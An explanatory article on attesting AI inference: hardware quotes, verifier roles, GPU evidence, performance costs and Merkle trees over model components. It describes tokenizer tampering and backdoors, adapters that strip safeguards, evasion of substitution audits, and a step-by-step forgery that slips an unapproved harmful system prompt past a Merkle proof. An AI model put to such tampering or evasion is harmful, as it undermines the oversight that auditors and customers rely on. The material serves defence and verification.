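# Attestation of AI model inference: hardware evidence, Merkle-tree binding of model components, and conformance levels

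## What does attestation of inference set out to prove?

Attestation of inference produces signed evidence that an answer came from a particular AI model running in a particular computing environment. Inference is the stage at which a trained model computes an output from an input. Most people and companies that use large language models send requests to a provider, which runs the model on its own machines and returns text. Attestation is an older computer security technique that lets a remote party check what software a machine is running, using signatures from a key held inside the processor. Engineers are now extending it from firmware and operating systems to AI models, so that a customer, an auditor or a regulator need not rely on the provider's claim about which model answered.

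### The substitution problem

Text from a remote service carries no proof of its origin. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) stated the problem formally in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*. A provider advertises one model, and the customer expects answers that follow that model's probability distribution for every prompt. The provider may in fact be running a smaller model of the same family, a model from another developer, a fine-tuned variant, or a quantized copy, whose weights are stored at lower numerical precision to save memory. An auditor must decide, usually from prompts and answers alone, whether the actual distribution equals the advertised one. The obvious motive for substitution is to save money, though a provider might also reroute requests to a different version when its servers are busy.

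Regulators worry less about price than about safety. *Cryptographically Verifiable Inference Chain for AI Agent Computational Provenance* (Krishnan, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) describes "model masquerading", in which a deployer replaces an audited model with a cheaper one that has weaker safety properties, or fine-tunes the weights to remove safeguards while keeping the model's name.

There is some evidence of model substitution, mostly from the grey market. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers that offer access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 in places where the developers do not sell it. The study found 17 such services in use across 187 academic papers and tested 24 endpoints from three of the services. Eleven endpoints failed a fingerprint test, which compares answers to chosen prompts with the known response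 patterns of reference models. On a medical benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers. These figures do not apply to mainstream providers, and Zhang and colleagues caution that a fingerprint match is evidence of which model is behind an endpoint, but not proof.

Cai and colleagues found weaknesses in several tests of this kind when a provider wants to avoid detection. Text classifiers distinguished a quantized model from the original with accuracy near 50%, the level of guessing. A statistical comparison of batches of answers lost its power when only 20% of the answers came from the quantized model. A provider can also recognise well-known benchmark questions and send those to the original model. Checking for an exact match with a local copy's output could wrongly flag honest services, because differences in hardware and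 software meant that no commercial service exactly reproduced that output, even with randomness switched off. The probabilities that a model assigns to each word give a stronger signal, but many providers do not release them in full.

Detection has improved since then. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, scores each answer by how surprising it is under the advertised model, adjusts for settings that shift the whole batch, and counts the answers that remain extreme. With 200 requests and a provider substituting 10% of answers, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings, and its false-alarm rate stayed below 7% on 26 honest endpoints. It never detected the substitution in one of the other three settings, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model. The auditor also needs a copy of the advertised model's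 weights, which rules out most proprietary models. Even a successful audit applies to a batch of traffic, so a customer learns little from it about where any particular answer came from.

### What counts as "the model"

A model's output depends on its weights, which are the numbers that training produced, and on several other files and settings. Attestation treats each of these as a *model component*.

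| Component | What it does |
|---|---|
| Weights | Hold the numerical values learned in training |
| Configuration | Fixes the architecture and settings such as numerical precision |
| Tokenizer | Converts text into the integer codes on which the model computes, and converts its output back |
| Adapter | Adds a small set of extra weights to the original ones |
| Chat template | Arranges instructions and messages into the single sequence that the model reads |
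| System prompt | Gives standing instructions ahead of the user's message |

An operator or an intruder can change a model's behaviour by modifying the tokenizer, the adapter or the system prompt, without altering the weights file.

Editing a tokenizer's vocabulary file can change a user's request before it reaches the model. In the tokenizer of BERT, an early language model, the word "deny" has the code 9772 and "allow" has the code 3499. NVIDIA's *Secure LLM Tokenizers to Maintain Application Integrity* describes an edit that maps "deny" to 3499 as well. When the user then types "deny all unauthorized users", the model receives the codes for "allow all unauthorized users". *Training-free Lexical Backdoor Attacks on Language Models* (2023) had already proposed swapping the tokenizer to plant a backdoor without retraining. Divyanshu (2026), in *Tokenizer Tampering*, a post from the security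 company HiddenLayer, reports the same weakness on the output side of a newer model, Phi-4, where one edited vocabulary entry changed the commands that reached other software.

Adapters are designed to change a model's behaviour with little computation. In the most common type, if *W* is a matrix of weights in the original model, the adapter supplies two much smaller matrices *B* and *A*, and the model computes with *W* + *BA*. The file that holds *W* does not change. Suppose a hospital approves a model after tests show that it refuses to recommend doses without a clinician's review. The operator could train an adapter on examples of the opposite behaviour and load it alongside the approved weights. A check of the original weights file would not reveal the adapter. This example is hypothetical, but Krishnan and colleagues fear the same outcome from fine-tuning.

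xAI has twice attributed misbehavior by its chatbot Grok to the system prompt. In May 2025, after Grok had brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in its responses, xAI said that someone had circumvented its review process for prompt changes, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). In July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks on X, and xAI blamed a faulty system prompt rather than the underlying model, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. Both explanations are the company's own, and outsiders had no signed record of the prompt to check them against. Text-based audits would not necessarily help either. *API-TAIL*, for example, treats a provider's default system prompt as legitimate variation and tries to adjust for it.

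An attestation scheme that covers only the weights leaves the model's other components unverified. Newer proposals cover these components as well, often by combining their hashes in a Merkle tree.

### The basic terms

A *hash* is a short, fixed-length string computed from a file of any size. The widely used function SHA-256 produces a 256-bit hash. Changing one bit of the file produces an unrelated hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same SHA-256 hash. The holder of a private key can use it to put a *digital signature* on a message, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the private key signed exactly that message.

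*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) explains that a provider's signature on an answer shows that the provider's software held the private key, but doesn't identify that software. If the provider has swapped the model, its signed records will still be well formed, but they will be wrong. The evidence therefore has to come from below the software that the provider controls.

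A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is a part of a processor, or a virtual machine the processor protects, whose memory the machine's operator cannot read or change. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), even the operating system's kernel cannot access a TEE's memory, and debugging features are off inside it. The hardware also records *measurements*, hashes of the code or data it loads, so that later changes can be detected.

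On request, the hardware produces a *quote*, a signed statement that contains the measurements and a small field, the *report data*, which the caller fills in. The party checking the quote first sends a *nonce*, a single-use random number, and expects to find it in the signed statement. Without the nonce, an operator could save a quote made while the approved software was running, change the software, and present the old quote again. The checking party then verifies the signature and compares the measurements with *reference values*, the measurements it expects from an approved system.

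Sokolov combined these parts in a small experiment using a software emulation of a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip that stores measurements in registers and signs them in a "quote". He reserved one register for the model. A fresh quote with the expected registers passed. After he changed the model's register, the signature was still valid, but the measurements no longer matched the reference values. An old quote failed when he sent a new nonce, and a forged output failed because the quote contained a hash of the original output. The experiment demonstrates the protocol on one workstation, without a real security chip and with a stand-in value instead of the hash of an actual model.

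### Who produces the evidence and who judges it

*RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes the Internet Engineering Task Force's (IETF) general architecture for remote attestation, which divides the work into roles. The *attester* produces evidence about itself. The *verifier* appraises that evidence, and the *relying party* uses the verifier's conclusion to make a decision. An *endorser*, typically the manufacturer, vouches for the attester's ability to measure and sign correctly. A *reference value provider* supplies the measurements that the verifier should expect.

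In attested inference, the attester is the server that runs the model, including any graphics processors that do part of the computation. The endorser is Intel, AMD or NVIDIA. The relying party might be a customer deciding whether to send medical records, or a regulator checking that a company runs the model it registered. The verifier could be an independent service, or software that the customer runs.

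*RFC 9334* lets one organisation hold several roles. If an AI provider runs the server, supplies the reference values and operates the verifier, a positive verdict comes from the same company whose honesty was in question. The hardware signature still exists, but the customer benefits from it only by obtaining and checking it separately.

*Evidence*, such as a quote, is a set of claims that nobody has yet judged. An *attestation result* is what the verifier produces after comparing the evidence with reference values and applying a policy. Birkholz and colleagues describe two ways to get from evidence to a result. In the "passport" model, the attester sends evidence to the verifier, receives a result, and shows it to relying parties. In the "background-check" model, the relying party receives the evidence and forwards it to a verifier of its choice. A customer who sees only a result must trust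 whoever issued it. The relying party also applies its own policy, so a bank might reject a server with outdated firmware that a less cautious customer would accept.

### Three claims that need different evidence

When a provider says that its inference is "attested", it may be making any of three claims.

*The machine is genuine.* The quote's signature leads back to a certificate from the manufacturer, so the verifier can conclude that a real processor with its protections switched on produced the quote. This alone doesn't show which model ran, since a genuine machine can run any model its operator chooses.

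To prove that the approved model was loaded on the machine, the measurements must cover the model's components as well as the firmware and operating system. Sokolov points out that measuring the model is a separate engineering commitment that not all deployments make today. If a provider's quote covers only the operating system, the provider could later load different weights from disk, and the quote would look the same.

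*This answer came from that model.* A server may hold the approved model in memory and still pass some requests to a cheaper machine. Krishnan and colleagues also list the case where someone attaches valid proof from an earlier run to a new output. To exclude both, the scheme has to tie the particular request and response to the attested environment, for example through a hash in the report data, and the software that does this must also be measured. This claim matters most to a customer disputing a single answer, and it depends on the other two.

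None of the three proves that the answer is correct or safe. An approved model on a genuine machine can invent a legal citation or help with a harmful request, and the evidence will still be valid. Attestation can show that the model in use is the one that somebody evaluated, but not that the evaluation was any good.

A zero-knowledge proof of inference is another way to prove where an answer came from. It shows mathematically that weights with a given hash, applied to a given input, produce a given output, without revealing the weights. It proves the computation and requires no trust in a chip manufacturer, whereas attestation proves the state of the platform on which the computation ran. But zero-knowledge proofs are much slower. Krishnan and colleagues put their practical limit at roughly 100 million parameters, with minutes to hours for each inference, while TEE quotes add milliseconds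 of overhead on models a thousand times larger.

### How settled the field is

General attestation methods are fairly mature, but the parts specific to AI are not. *RFC 9334*, which describes an architecture for attestation, represents IETF consensus, but its status is informational and it is not an internet standard. The Entity Attestation Token, a format for carrying attestation claims, became a Proposed Standard in 2025. Sokolov notes that the formats for attestation results were still drafts in mid-2026.

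Specifications for attesting a model, or a single answer, have less standing than that. The document by Krishnan and colleagues, who work at JPMorgan Chase, Oracle, Telefónica and Aryaka, is an individual draft from March 2026 that expires on 19 September 2026. Anyone may submit such a draft, and publication does not mean that the IETF agrees with it. Most of the schemes that grade evidence into conformance levels are also individual drafts or vendor specifications from 2026.

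## What does the hardware sign, and how is the signature checked?

In attested inference, the machine that produces the quote is usually a *confidential virtual machine*. Cloud servers run many virtual machines under a *hypervisor*, a control program that can normally read all of their memory. The processor encrypts a confidential virtual machine's memory with keys that the hypervisor never holds. The two main versions for servers are Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging (SEV-SNP). Each manufacturer defines its own quote format.

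### From power-on to quote on an Intel processor

The hypervisor still builds the virtual machine, so the processor needs a record of what it built. The TDX Module, Intel software that runs in a protected processor mode, keeps that record. According to the module's base specification (Intel, 2025), the module starts a SHA-384 hash at the beginning of the build. Each time the hypervisor adds a page of memory, the module feeds the page's address into the hash, followed by the page's contents in chunks of 256 bytes. The loader may leave out the contents of a page that the virtual machine will wipe before using it. When the build ends, the module fixes the result in a register called MRTD, and later attempts to add pages in this way fail. If the host substitutes different startup firmware, MRTD will hold a different value.

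The virtual machine then starts, and its firmware loads a bootloader and an operating system that were not in memory during the build. TDX provides four runtime measurement registers (RTMRs) for these later stages. They begin at zero, and software in the virtual machine can change them in only one way:

RTMR[i] = SHA384( RTMR[i] || x )

Each update joins the register's old value to the hash of the item about to run, then hashes the result. Suppose the register starts at 0, the firmware loads a bootloader with hash *a*, and the bootloader then loads a kernel with hash *b*. The register ends at SHA384( SHA384( 0 || *a* ) || *b* ). Loading the same two items in the opposite order gives SHA384( SHA384( 0 || *b* ) || *a* ), an unrelated number.

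This dependence on order stops a later program from hiding an earlier one. If an attacker replaces the bootloader, the firmware records the replacement's hash before running it. The replacement can then extend the register any number of times, but it cannot reset it, and nobody knows a practical way to find an *x* that would return the register to the approved value. The method works only if each stage measures the next. If an approved operating system starts programs without measuring them, the registers stay the same whatever those programs are. Since version 6.16, the Linux kernel has let software inside the virtual machine read and extend all four registers.

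To obtain a quote, software in the virtual machine calls the TDX Module and passes it the report data. The module returns a report containing MRTD, the RTMRs, the machine's settings, the processor's firmware versions and the report data. This report is protected only by a code computed with a secret key inside the processor, so no other machine can check it. A *quoting enclave*, a small program protected by an older Intel technology called SGX, checks the code and signs the report with its own key. A second enclave has already certified that key, using a key that Intel certified. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) describes an Intel service whose certificates tie the second enclave's key to one platform. On some newer platforms, a security engine and a special virtual machine replace the enclaves.

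### The same steps on an AMD processor

On AMD's chips, a separate core called the Secure Processor measures the virtual machine at launch and later signs the report. AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025) defines the report format. Debian's *abi.go*, a source file from a library that reads these reports, gives the field sizes as 48 bytes for the launch measurement, 32 for host data and 64 for report data. The host supplies the host data at launch. Because the host is untrusted, this field is useful only when the verifier compares it with a value it already expects.

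The report has no registers that the virtual machine can extend after launch, so operators put more into the launch measurement. In *AMD SEV-SNP attestation report key fields*, Secret Network says its measurement covers the firmware, the kernel and its command line, the initial and root file systems, and the file that lists the containers to run. Other operators add a virtual Trusted Platform Module, a software version of the security chip that Sokolov emulated.

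The virtual machine can request a signature made with either of two keys, according to the Linux kernel's *The Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation*. The Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) is derived from secrets unique to the chip, and the Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) comes from an AMD key service.

| Content | Intel TDX | AMD SEV-SNP |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the initial memory | MRTD | MEASUREMENT |
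| Hashes of software started later | RTMR0 to RTMR3 | None in the report itself |
| Values set by the host at launch | MRCONFIGID, MROWNER, MROWNERCONFIG | HOST_DATA |
| Data supplied by the caller | REPORTDATA | REPORT_DATA |
| Signing key | Quoting enclave's key | VCEK or VLEK |

The report data field can hold one 512-bit hash or two 256-bit hashes. Edgeless Systems' *AMD SEV-SNP attestation* describes a typical use, in which the company's Contrast software fills the field with a hash of the customer's nonce and the public key that the virtual machine uses for encrypted connections. If the quote did not cover that key, a host could show the customer a genuine quote from one machine and receive the customer's data on another.

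### What the verifier checks

A verifier has six checks to make on a quote.

1. It follows the certificates from the signing key up to the manufacturer's root certificate. Edgeless Systems builds AMD's top two certificates into its client program, so a dishonest server cannot supply its own.
2. It asks whether the manufacturer has revoked any certificate in the chain.
3. It compares the firmware versions in the quote with the oldest versions that its policy accepts. A processor with a known security flaw still produces authentic signatures. On Intel's chips, a fix at the level of the processor takes effect only after the platform restarts.
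4. It confirms that debugging is off, because the host can read and alter the memory of a virtual machine in debug mode.
5. It looks for its own nonce.
6. It compares the measurements with the reference values.

The last check needs the most judgement, because a verifier can't interpret a hash without knowing which software produced it. Two vendors have described how their own services handle this. Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, runs Model Vault Encrypted on confidential virtual machines. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* states that the machine image is open source and that anyone who rebuilds it will get the same measurements. A customer can then trace the hash in a quote to code that somebody has read. Prem, which sells a similar service, publishes the expected hashes with each release, but its *Attestation* lists reproducible images as future work. Until Prem releases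 them, its customers can confirm that a server runs what Prem published, but they can't trace the hash back to source code.

Reference values also go out of date. If the verifier's list still includes a release with a known vulnerability, an operator can run that release and pass the check. NVIDIA's *Appendix C. Component Responsibilities and Interfaces*, part of a reference design for confidential inference, therefore calls for rules for expiring and revoking reference values, and for operators to log which policy version each decision used.

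### Two ways to deliver the result

Cohere's service uses both delivery models in *RFC 9334*, depending on the processor. In each case, the Cohere OHTTP proxy, a program running on the customer's side, finally decides whether to connect.

On AMD machines, the service follows the background-check model. The proxy sends a new nonce, receives the raw evidence, verifies AMD's certificate chain and applies the approved policy itself. It sends the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA's verification service and checks the signature on the result. The proxy downloads its policies from GitHub but installs a release only if the signature is valid and ties the release to a public transparency log.

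On Intel machines, the service follows the passport model. The virtual machine sends its evidence to Intel Trust Authority, which returns a signed token if the evidence matches the registered policy. The virtual machine then sends this token to the proxy, which checks Intel's signature and the measurements but does not appraise the original quote. Each token is valid for a few minutes.

In both models, the virtual machine generates an encryption key pair and places the public key in the report data. The proxy encrypts requests with that key, so the host and the load balancer handle only ciphertext.

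The two models require the customer to trust different parties. In the background-check model, the customer relies on NVIDIA for the GPU verdict and on Cohere's proxy program for everything else. In the passport model, the customer also relies on Intel to judge the evidence honestly. Intel offers quotes showing that the token service ran unmodified code in SGX enclaves. This protects against a rogue employee operating the service, but Intel also designed SGX, so the quotes give little assurance to a customer who distrusts Intel.

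### The GPU's own evidence

Large models do most of their computation on GPUs, and a CPU quote does not measure a GPU's firmware, so the GPU has to produce its own evidence. However, *C8s* (2026), a design for running confidential workloads across a cluster, explains that a GPU in confidential mode also needs a CPU with matching protections, which serves as the trust anchor.

NVIDIA fuses a secret identity key into each GPU during manufacture. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of NVIDIA's design, describes how the GPU derives an attestation key from this secret and measurements of its firmware. Altered firmware would therefore produce a different key. Five certificates, two from the GPU and three from NVIDIA's driver, connect the attestation key to NVIDIA's root. The verifier checks with an NVIDIA server that each certificate is still valid. The verifier then retrieves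 a signed report that contains measurements and identifies the GPU's firmware and driver. *EnclaveX* (2026) notes that the GPU includes the relying party's nonce in this report.

NVIDIA publishes reference values in *reference integrity manifests*, which list the measurements expected from approved firmware and drivers. Its Remote Attestation Service compares the GPU's report with these manifests and returns a signed result. Prem receives the result as an Entity Attestation Token, with one part for the whole platform and another for each GPU. A customer who uses this service depends on NVIDIA as endorser, reference value provider and verifier.

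A valid result also means different things on different GPUs. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the H100 encrypts its traffic with the CPU but not its own memory or its direct links to other H100s, and that the later Blackwell generation encrypts both of those too. Prem's documentation treats active confidential mode on either generation as proof that GPU memory is encrypted. If the paper is right, this is false for the H100. The missing encryption matters mainly when an attacker has physical access to the server.

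### Tying the CPU and GPU together

Two valid reports can describe different machines. An operator could forward a customer's nonce to a confidential virtual machine in one rack and to a genuine GPU in another. Both would return fresh, correctly signed evidence, even if the virtual machine were sending its work to a third GPU whose protections are switched off.

Several designs solve this by placing the GPU's evidence under the CPU's signature. In *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026), the node obtains a signed NVIDIA report on all its GPUs, adds its own identifying details, and binds the combination into the report data of the TDX quote. Secret Network instead joins the fingerprint of the virtual machine's connection certificate to the nonce of the GPU report. A hash in the report data proves only that software in the virtual machine had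 the GPU report when it requested the quote. To conclude that the GPU belongs to that machine, the verifier must also recognise the software from its measurements and know that the software accepts reports only from GPUs attached to the machine.

Prem keeps the CPU and GPU reports separate. After a client requests GPU evidence, a router creates a single-use session that lasts up to five minutes and sends the client's next request to the same group of GPUs. Prem calls this cryptographic proof that the attested GPUs processed the data, but the signatures alone don't prove that, because the link depends on the router behaving as described. A customer would also need evidence about the router's software.

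None of these combined formats comes from a standards body. *CCxTrust* (2024) presents a research prototype that merges evidence from a CPU and a Trusted Platform Module into one report, and *C8s* defines a combined report for each node in its cluster design. Cohere checks CPU and GPU evidence together, and NVIDIA describes its verification service as accepting a bundle of both. A more direct solution would extend the virtual machine's protected boundary to include the device. Intel has published guidance for this under the name TDX Connect, including a guide for device makers dated May 2025. *Confidential LLM Inference* described TDX Connect and AMD's counterpart as still in development in September 2025.

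### What confidential mode costs

Published figures for the loss of throughput range from almost nothing to more than a third. In 2026 NVIDIA reported that confidential inference reached up to 98% of normal throughput. It tested a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters on an HGX B300 server, with 4 to 256 simultaneous requests. With inputs and outputs of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), the loss was 2.0% at 4 requests and peaked at 7.5% at 128. With inputs of 8,192 tokens, the loss stayed between 1.0% and 3.6%. Only two of the fourteen settings reached 98%, and the median loss was 3.5%.

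An independent test on an older GPU, the H100, found a larger penalty. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) used a rented Google Cloud machine with one H100. With Mistral-7B receiving 10 requests per second, throughput fell from 1,459 tokens per second in normal mode to 1,239 in confidential mode, a loss of 15.0%. A Qwen model with 30 billion parameters lost 17.5% at 5 requests per second. (The paper gives 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides the gap by the confidential throughput instead of the normal one.) In these fixed-rate runs, the first token also took 22% to 28% longer to arrive. The paper reports no batch sizes for them, but in a separate test with 100 Mistral requests always in progress, throughput fell by 14%.

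Asad and Grunseid (2026) attribute the slowdown to communication rather than arithmetic in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. Their company, Confidential.ai, compared normal and confidential modes on the same server of B200 GPUs. Sending one piece of work from the CPU to a GPU took 3.45 microseconds in normal mode and 15.7 in confidential mode. vLLM, a widely used serving program, sent about 185 pieces for each step of text generation, so the extra 12 microseconds per piece added roughly 2.2 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.5. With a batch of eight requests, throughput fell by a third. A larger batch spreads this fixed delay over more requests, and bundling the pieces into fewer submissions removes most of it. When several GPUs share a model, encrypting the traffic between them adds a second delay, which depends on how much data they exchange.

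Software settings can matter more than the hardware. An unmodified version of the serving program SGLang lost up to 39% of its performance on a small model, because confidential mode prevented it from copying results back to the CPU while the GPU kept computing. With NVIDIA's patches, the median loss for a larger model on one GPU was 1.2% across ten combinations of input and output length.

| Measurement | Hardware | Model | Load | Throughput lost |
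|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | HGX B300 | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 4 to 256 requests at once | 1.0–7.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid, patched software | Eight B200s | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 32 at once, 256-token outputs | 1.9–11.1% |
| Asad and Grunseid, unmodified software | One B200 | Qwen3-8B | 16 to 64 at once | 34–39% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Mistral-7B | 10 requests per second | 15.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 5 requests per second | 17.5% |
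| *Confidential LLM Inference* | One H100 NVL | Llama2 7B | Various batch and input sizes | 4.4–7.5% |

The first two rows use the same model. At 32 requests and inputs of about 8,000 tokens, NVIDIA lost 1.0% and Asad and Grunseid lost 8.3%. However, NVIDIA used newer GPUs and outputs four times as long, and Asad and Grunseid had switched off some optimisations for that test. The H100 results also differ. The cause is unclear because the two studies used different host processors, models and loads, and Wang and colleagues did not profile their system. They suggest reserving 15% to 25% extra capacity on similar machines before testing with real traffic.

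These figures exclude the overhead of attestation itself. NVIDIA says the exchange normally happens once, at startup, and adds no delay to individual requests. That holds when one quote covers many answers, but a scheme that requires fresh hardware evidence for each answer would add the overhead to every request.

### Why the quote does not cover the model

None of the measurements described so far covers the model's weights. MRTD and AMD's launch measurement are final before the virtual machine starts, and operators normally load the weights afterwards from a disk or a network store, partly because the files are so large. The 397-billion-parameter model in NVIDIA's test occupies roughly 400 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, or about 1.6 billion of the 256-byte chunks that the TDX Module hashes. Including the weights would also change the launch measurement with every new version of the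 model. The GPU's report identifies firmware and a driver but doesn't cover the data in the GPU's memory.

NVIDIA's reference design follows the usual sequence. The verifier checks the CPU, the GPU, the virtual machine, its software image, the runtime policy and the nonce. If they pass, a key broker releases a decryption key, and the running software fetches the encrypted model and decrypts it. This protects the model's owner, since only approved software receives the key. But the hardware evidence is complete before the weights arrive, so it doesn't cover them. For the quote to cover them, measured software inside the virtual machine has to hash the model and put the result into a runtime register or the report data.

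## How does a Merkle tree reduce a model to one hash?

A quote has room for only a few short values, so measured software first has to reduce all of a model's files to one hash. The simplest way is to join the files into one string and hash that. A *Merkle tree* also produces one hash, the *model root hash*, but it lets someone check one part of the model without having the rest.

### Building the tree

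*RFC 9162*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, defines the tree precisely. The IETF published it as an experimental protocol, not an internet standard. It concerns public logs of website certificates, but the tree construction works for any ordered list of items.

Write H for a hash function such as SHA-256, and || for joining two strings of bytes. Each item *d* in the list gets a *leaf hash*:

leaf(d) = H( 0x00 || d )

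Two neighbouring hashes *L* and *R* then combine into a *parent hash*:

parent(L, R) = H( 0x01 || L || R )

Here 0x00 and 0x01 are single bytes that mark the two kinds of input. The builder hashes every item, combines neighbouring hashes into parents, and repeats this with the parents until one hash remains, called the *root*. The number of items fixes the shape of the tree. If that number isn't a power of two, the builder splits the list so that the left part holds the largest power of two smaller than the total. For example, seven items split into four and three.

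Changing one bit of an item changes its leaf hash, which changes the parent hash, and so on up to the root. An *inclusion proof* for an item is the shortest list of other hashes that lets a verifier recompute the root from that item.

### Why leaves and parents need different prefixes

Without the two prefixes, a leaf hash would be H(*d*) and a parent hash would be H(*L* || *R*). A 64-byte file containing *L* followed by *R* would then have the same hash as the parent of *L* and *R*, so a verifier could not tell whether that hash stood for one file or for two branches.

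A dishonest operator could use this to get an unapproved system prompt accepted:

1. The operator writes a harmful prompt *a* and some filler *b*, and computes H(*a*) and H(*b*).
2. The operator saves these two hashes as a 64-byte file and submits it for approval with the rest of the model. To an auditor, the file looks like a checksum or a key.
3. The auditor approves the model and records its root.
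4. The operator later presents prompt *a* as an approved component, with a proof that begins with H(*b*). The verifier computes H( H(*a*) || H(*b*) ), which is the hash of the approved file. The rest of the proof leads to the approved root.

Without prefixes, the forged proof passes even though the auditor never saw the prompt, and the forgery doesn't require breaking SHA-256. With the prefixes, the approved file hashes to H( 0x00 || *x* || *y* ), where *x* and *y* are the two saved hashes. The forged proof gives H( 0x01 || *x* || *y* ), an unrelated value, so the check fails.

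Laurie and colleagues require the prefixes for this reason. Their verification procedure adds a second safeguard. The verifier needs the number of items in the tree and the position it is checking, and it rejects any proof of the wrong length, including the forged proof, which is one hash too long. Xet, the storage protocol behind the model-sharing site Hugging Face, separates its hashes with keys instead of prefixes. *Hashing*, a page of its specification, specifies that leaf hashes are computed using the BLAKE3 hash function with a fixed key for data.

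### Agreeing on the bytes

Two honest parties with the same model will compute different roots unless they agree on exactly which bytes go into the tree. They first have to agree on the set of files. The documentation for Sigstore's *model_signing*, an open source library for signing models, shows how a signer can exclude the README and Git's version-control files. A second party who includes the README will get a different root. A verifier should also read the list of exclusions, because a signature doesn't protect files that the signer left out.

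Names matter because a tree over contents alone would not record which content belongs to which file. In such a tree, an operator could swap the names of two adapters, one for doctors and one for patients, without changing any leaf hash. Order matters because parent(*L*, *R*) and parent(*R*, *L*) are different. The ordering rule needs to be more precise than "sort by name", since some programs put shard-10 before shard-2 and others after.

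Lengths prevent another ambiguity. If the builder simply joined each name to its contents, a file called "a" containing "bc" and a file called "ab" containing "c" would both yield "abc". One record that avoids this is:

d = length of name || name || file size || SHA-256(contents)

The name is in UTF-8, and each of the two numbers takes eight bytes. This format is an example, not a standard. The file size isn't needed for security, but it lets a verifier reject an incomplete download before hashing it.

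Adding a space or changing the line endings in a configuration file changes its hash, even though the file's meaning stays the same. The parties can agree never to reformat a file, or they can convert every file to a *canonical* form, the one permitted way to write the same content, before hashing. A system prompt may not exist as a file, and many prompts contain the current date, which would change the root every day. Hashing the prompt with a placeholder for the date avoids this, provided that measured software fills in the placeholder.

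### A model with eight components

This example uses a model with four weight files, or *shards*, plus a configuration, a tokenizer, an adapter and a system prompt. For simplicity, the chat template counts as part of the configuration. The tree has eight leaf hashes, h1 to h8, and each parent's name shows which leaves it covers.

```
                                  root
                           /                \
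                h1234                               h5678
              /       \                           /       \
        h12               h34               h56               h78
       /   \             /   \             /   \             /   \
    h1       h2       h3       h4       h5       h6       h7       h8
  shard 1  shard 2  shard 3  shard 4  config  tokenizer adapter  prompt
```

If the operator edits the system prompt, h8, h78, h5678 and the root change, while the other 11 of the 15 hashes stay the same. To compute the new root, the operator hashes the new prompt and then three 65-byte parent inputs, without reading the weights again.

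Now suppose a customer has a copy of the tokenizer and wants to know whether it belongs to the model with this root. The operator sends three hashes: h5, h78 and h1234. With SHA-256 they take up 3 × 32 = 96 bytes. The customer then computes:

1. h6 from the tokenizer file
2. h56 = H( 0x01 || h5 || h6 )
3. h5678 = H( 0x01 || h56 || h78 )
4. root = H( 0x01 || h1234 || h5678 )

If the last value equals the trusted root, the tokenizer is the sixth component of that model. A tokenizer edited to turn "deny" into "allow" would give a different h6, and the last value would not match. The customer can check this without receiving the weights, the adapter or the system prompt. If the operator later changes the prompt, h78 changes, so the customer needs a new proof and a trusted copy of the new root.

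Proofs grow slowly as the tree grows. For a model with 1,000 components, a proof needs at most ten hashes, or 320 bytes. With eight components, sending all the leaf hashes would take 256 bytes, so the benefit of the tree is privacy. The customer in the example learns h78 but can't recover h7 or h8 from it.

This privacy is weaker when a component is short or predictable. A proof for the adapter contains h8, the hash of the system prompt, so anyone who receives the proof can hash a guess at the prompt and compare the result with h8. Adding 32 random bytes to each record prevents this guessing, and the operator reveals those bytes only to people entitled to see the component.

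An inclusion proof can't rule out additional components. A proof for the approved adapter would still be valid if the model contained a second, unapproved one. To rule that out, the verifier needs the full list of components, or a specification that reserves one position for each kind of component and requires the operator to enter "none" in any empty position. An inclusion proof for "none" in the adapter's position would then show that the root covers no adapter, though the server's software could still load one.

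### Trees over disk blocks

The leaves of a Merkle tree can also be fixed-size blocks of a disk. The Linux kernel's dm-verity subsystem uses such a tree to check data as programs read it. Tinfoil (2026), which sells attested inference, applies dm-verity to model weights with its tool Modelwrap, and the serving program needs no changes. When the program reads a block, dm-verity hashes it, follows the tree up to the root, and compares the result with a root hash it already holds. If the two differ, the program gets a read error instead of the data.

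A model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each occupies 140 GB. The weights fill about 34.2 million blocks of 4,096 bytes. One block can hold 128 hashes of 32 bytes, so each block of hashes covers 128 blocks on the level below.

| Level | Hashes on this level | Blocks needed to store them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34,179,688 | 267,029 |
| 2 | 267,029 | 2,087 |
| 3 | 2,087 | 17 |
| 4 | 17 | 1 |

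The root is the hash of the single block on level 4. The four levels contain 269,134 blocks, or about 1.1 GB, which adds 0.8% to the size of the model. Almost all of this comes from the first level, which stores a 32-byte hash for every 4,096 bytes of data. Tinfoil measured the same 0.8% overhead on its own models.

The wide branches suit a computer that checks its own disk, because a single read requires computing at most five hashes, one for the data block and one for each of the four hash blocks above it. A tree that combined hashes in pairs would have 26 levels above the leaves and would need about 2.2 GB if the operator stored every hash. However, it would give a remote party shorter proofs of at most 26 hashes (832 bytes), compared with four blocks (about 16 KB) for the wide tree.

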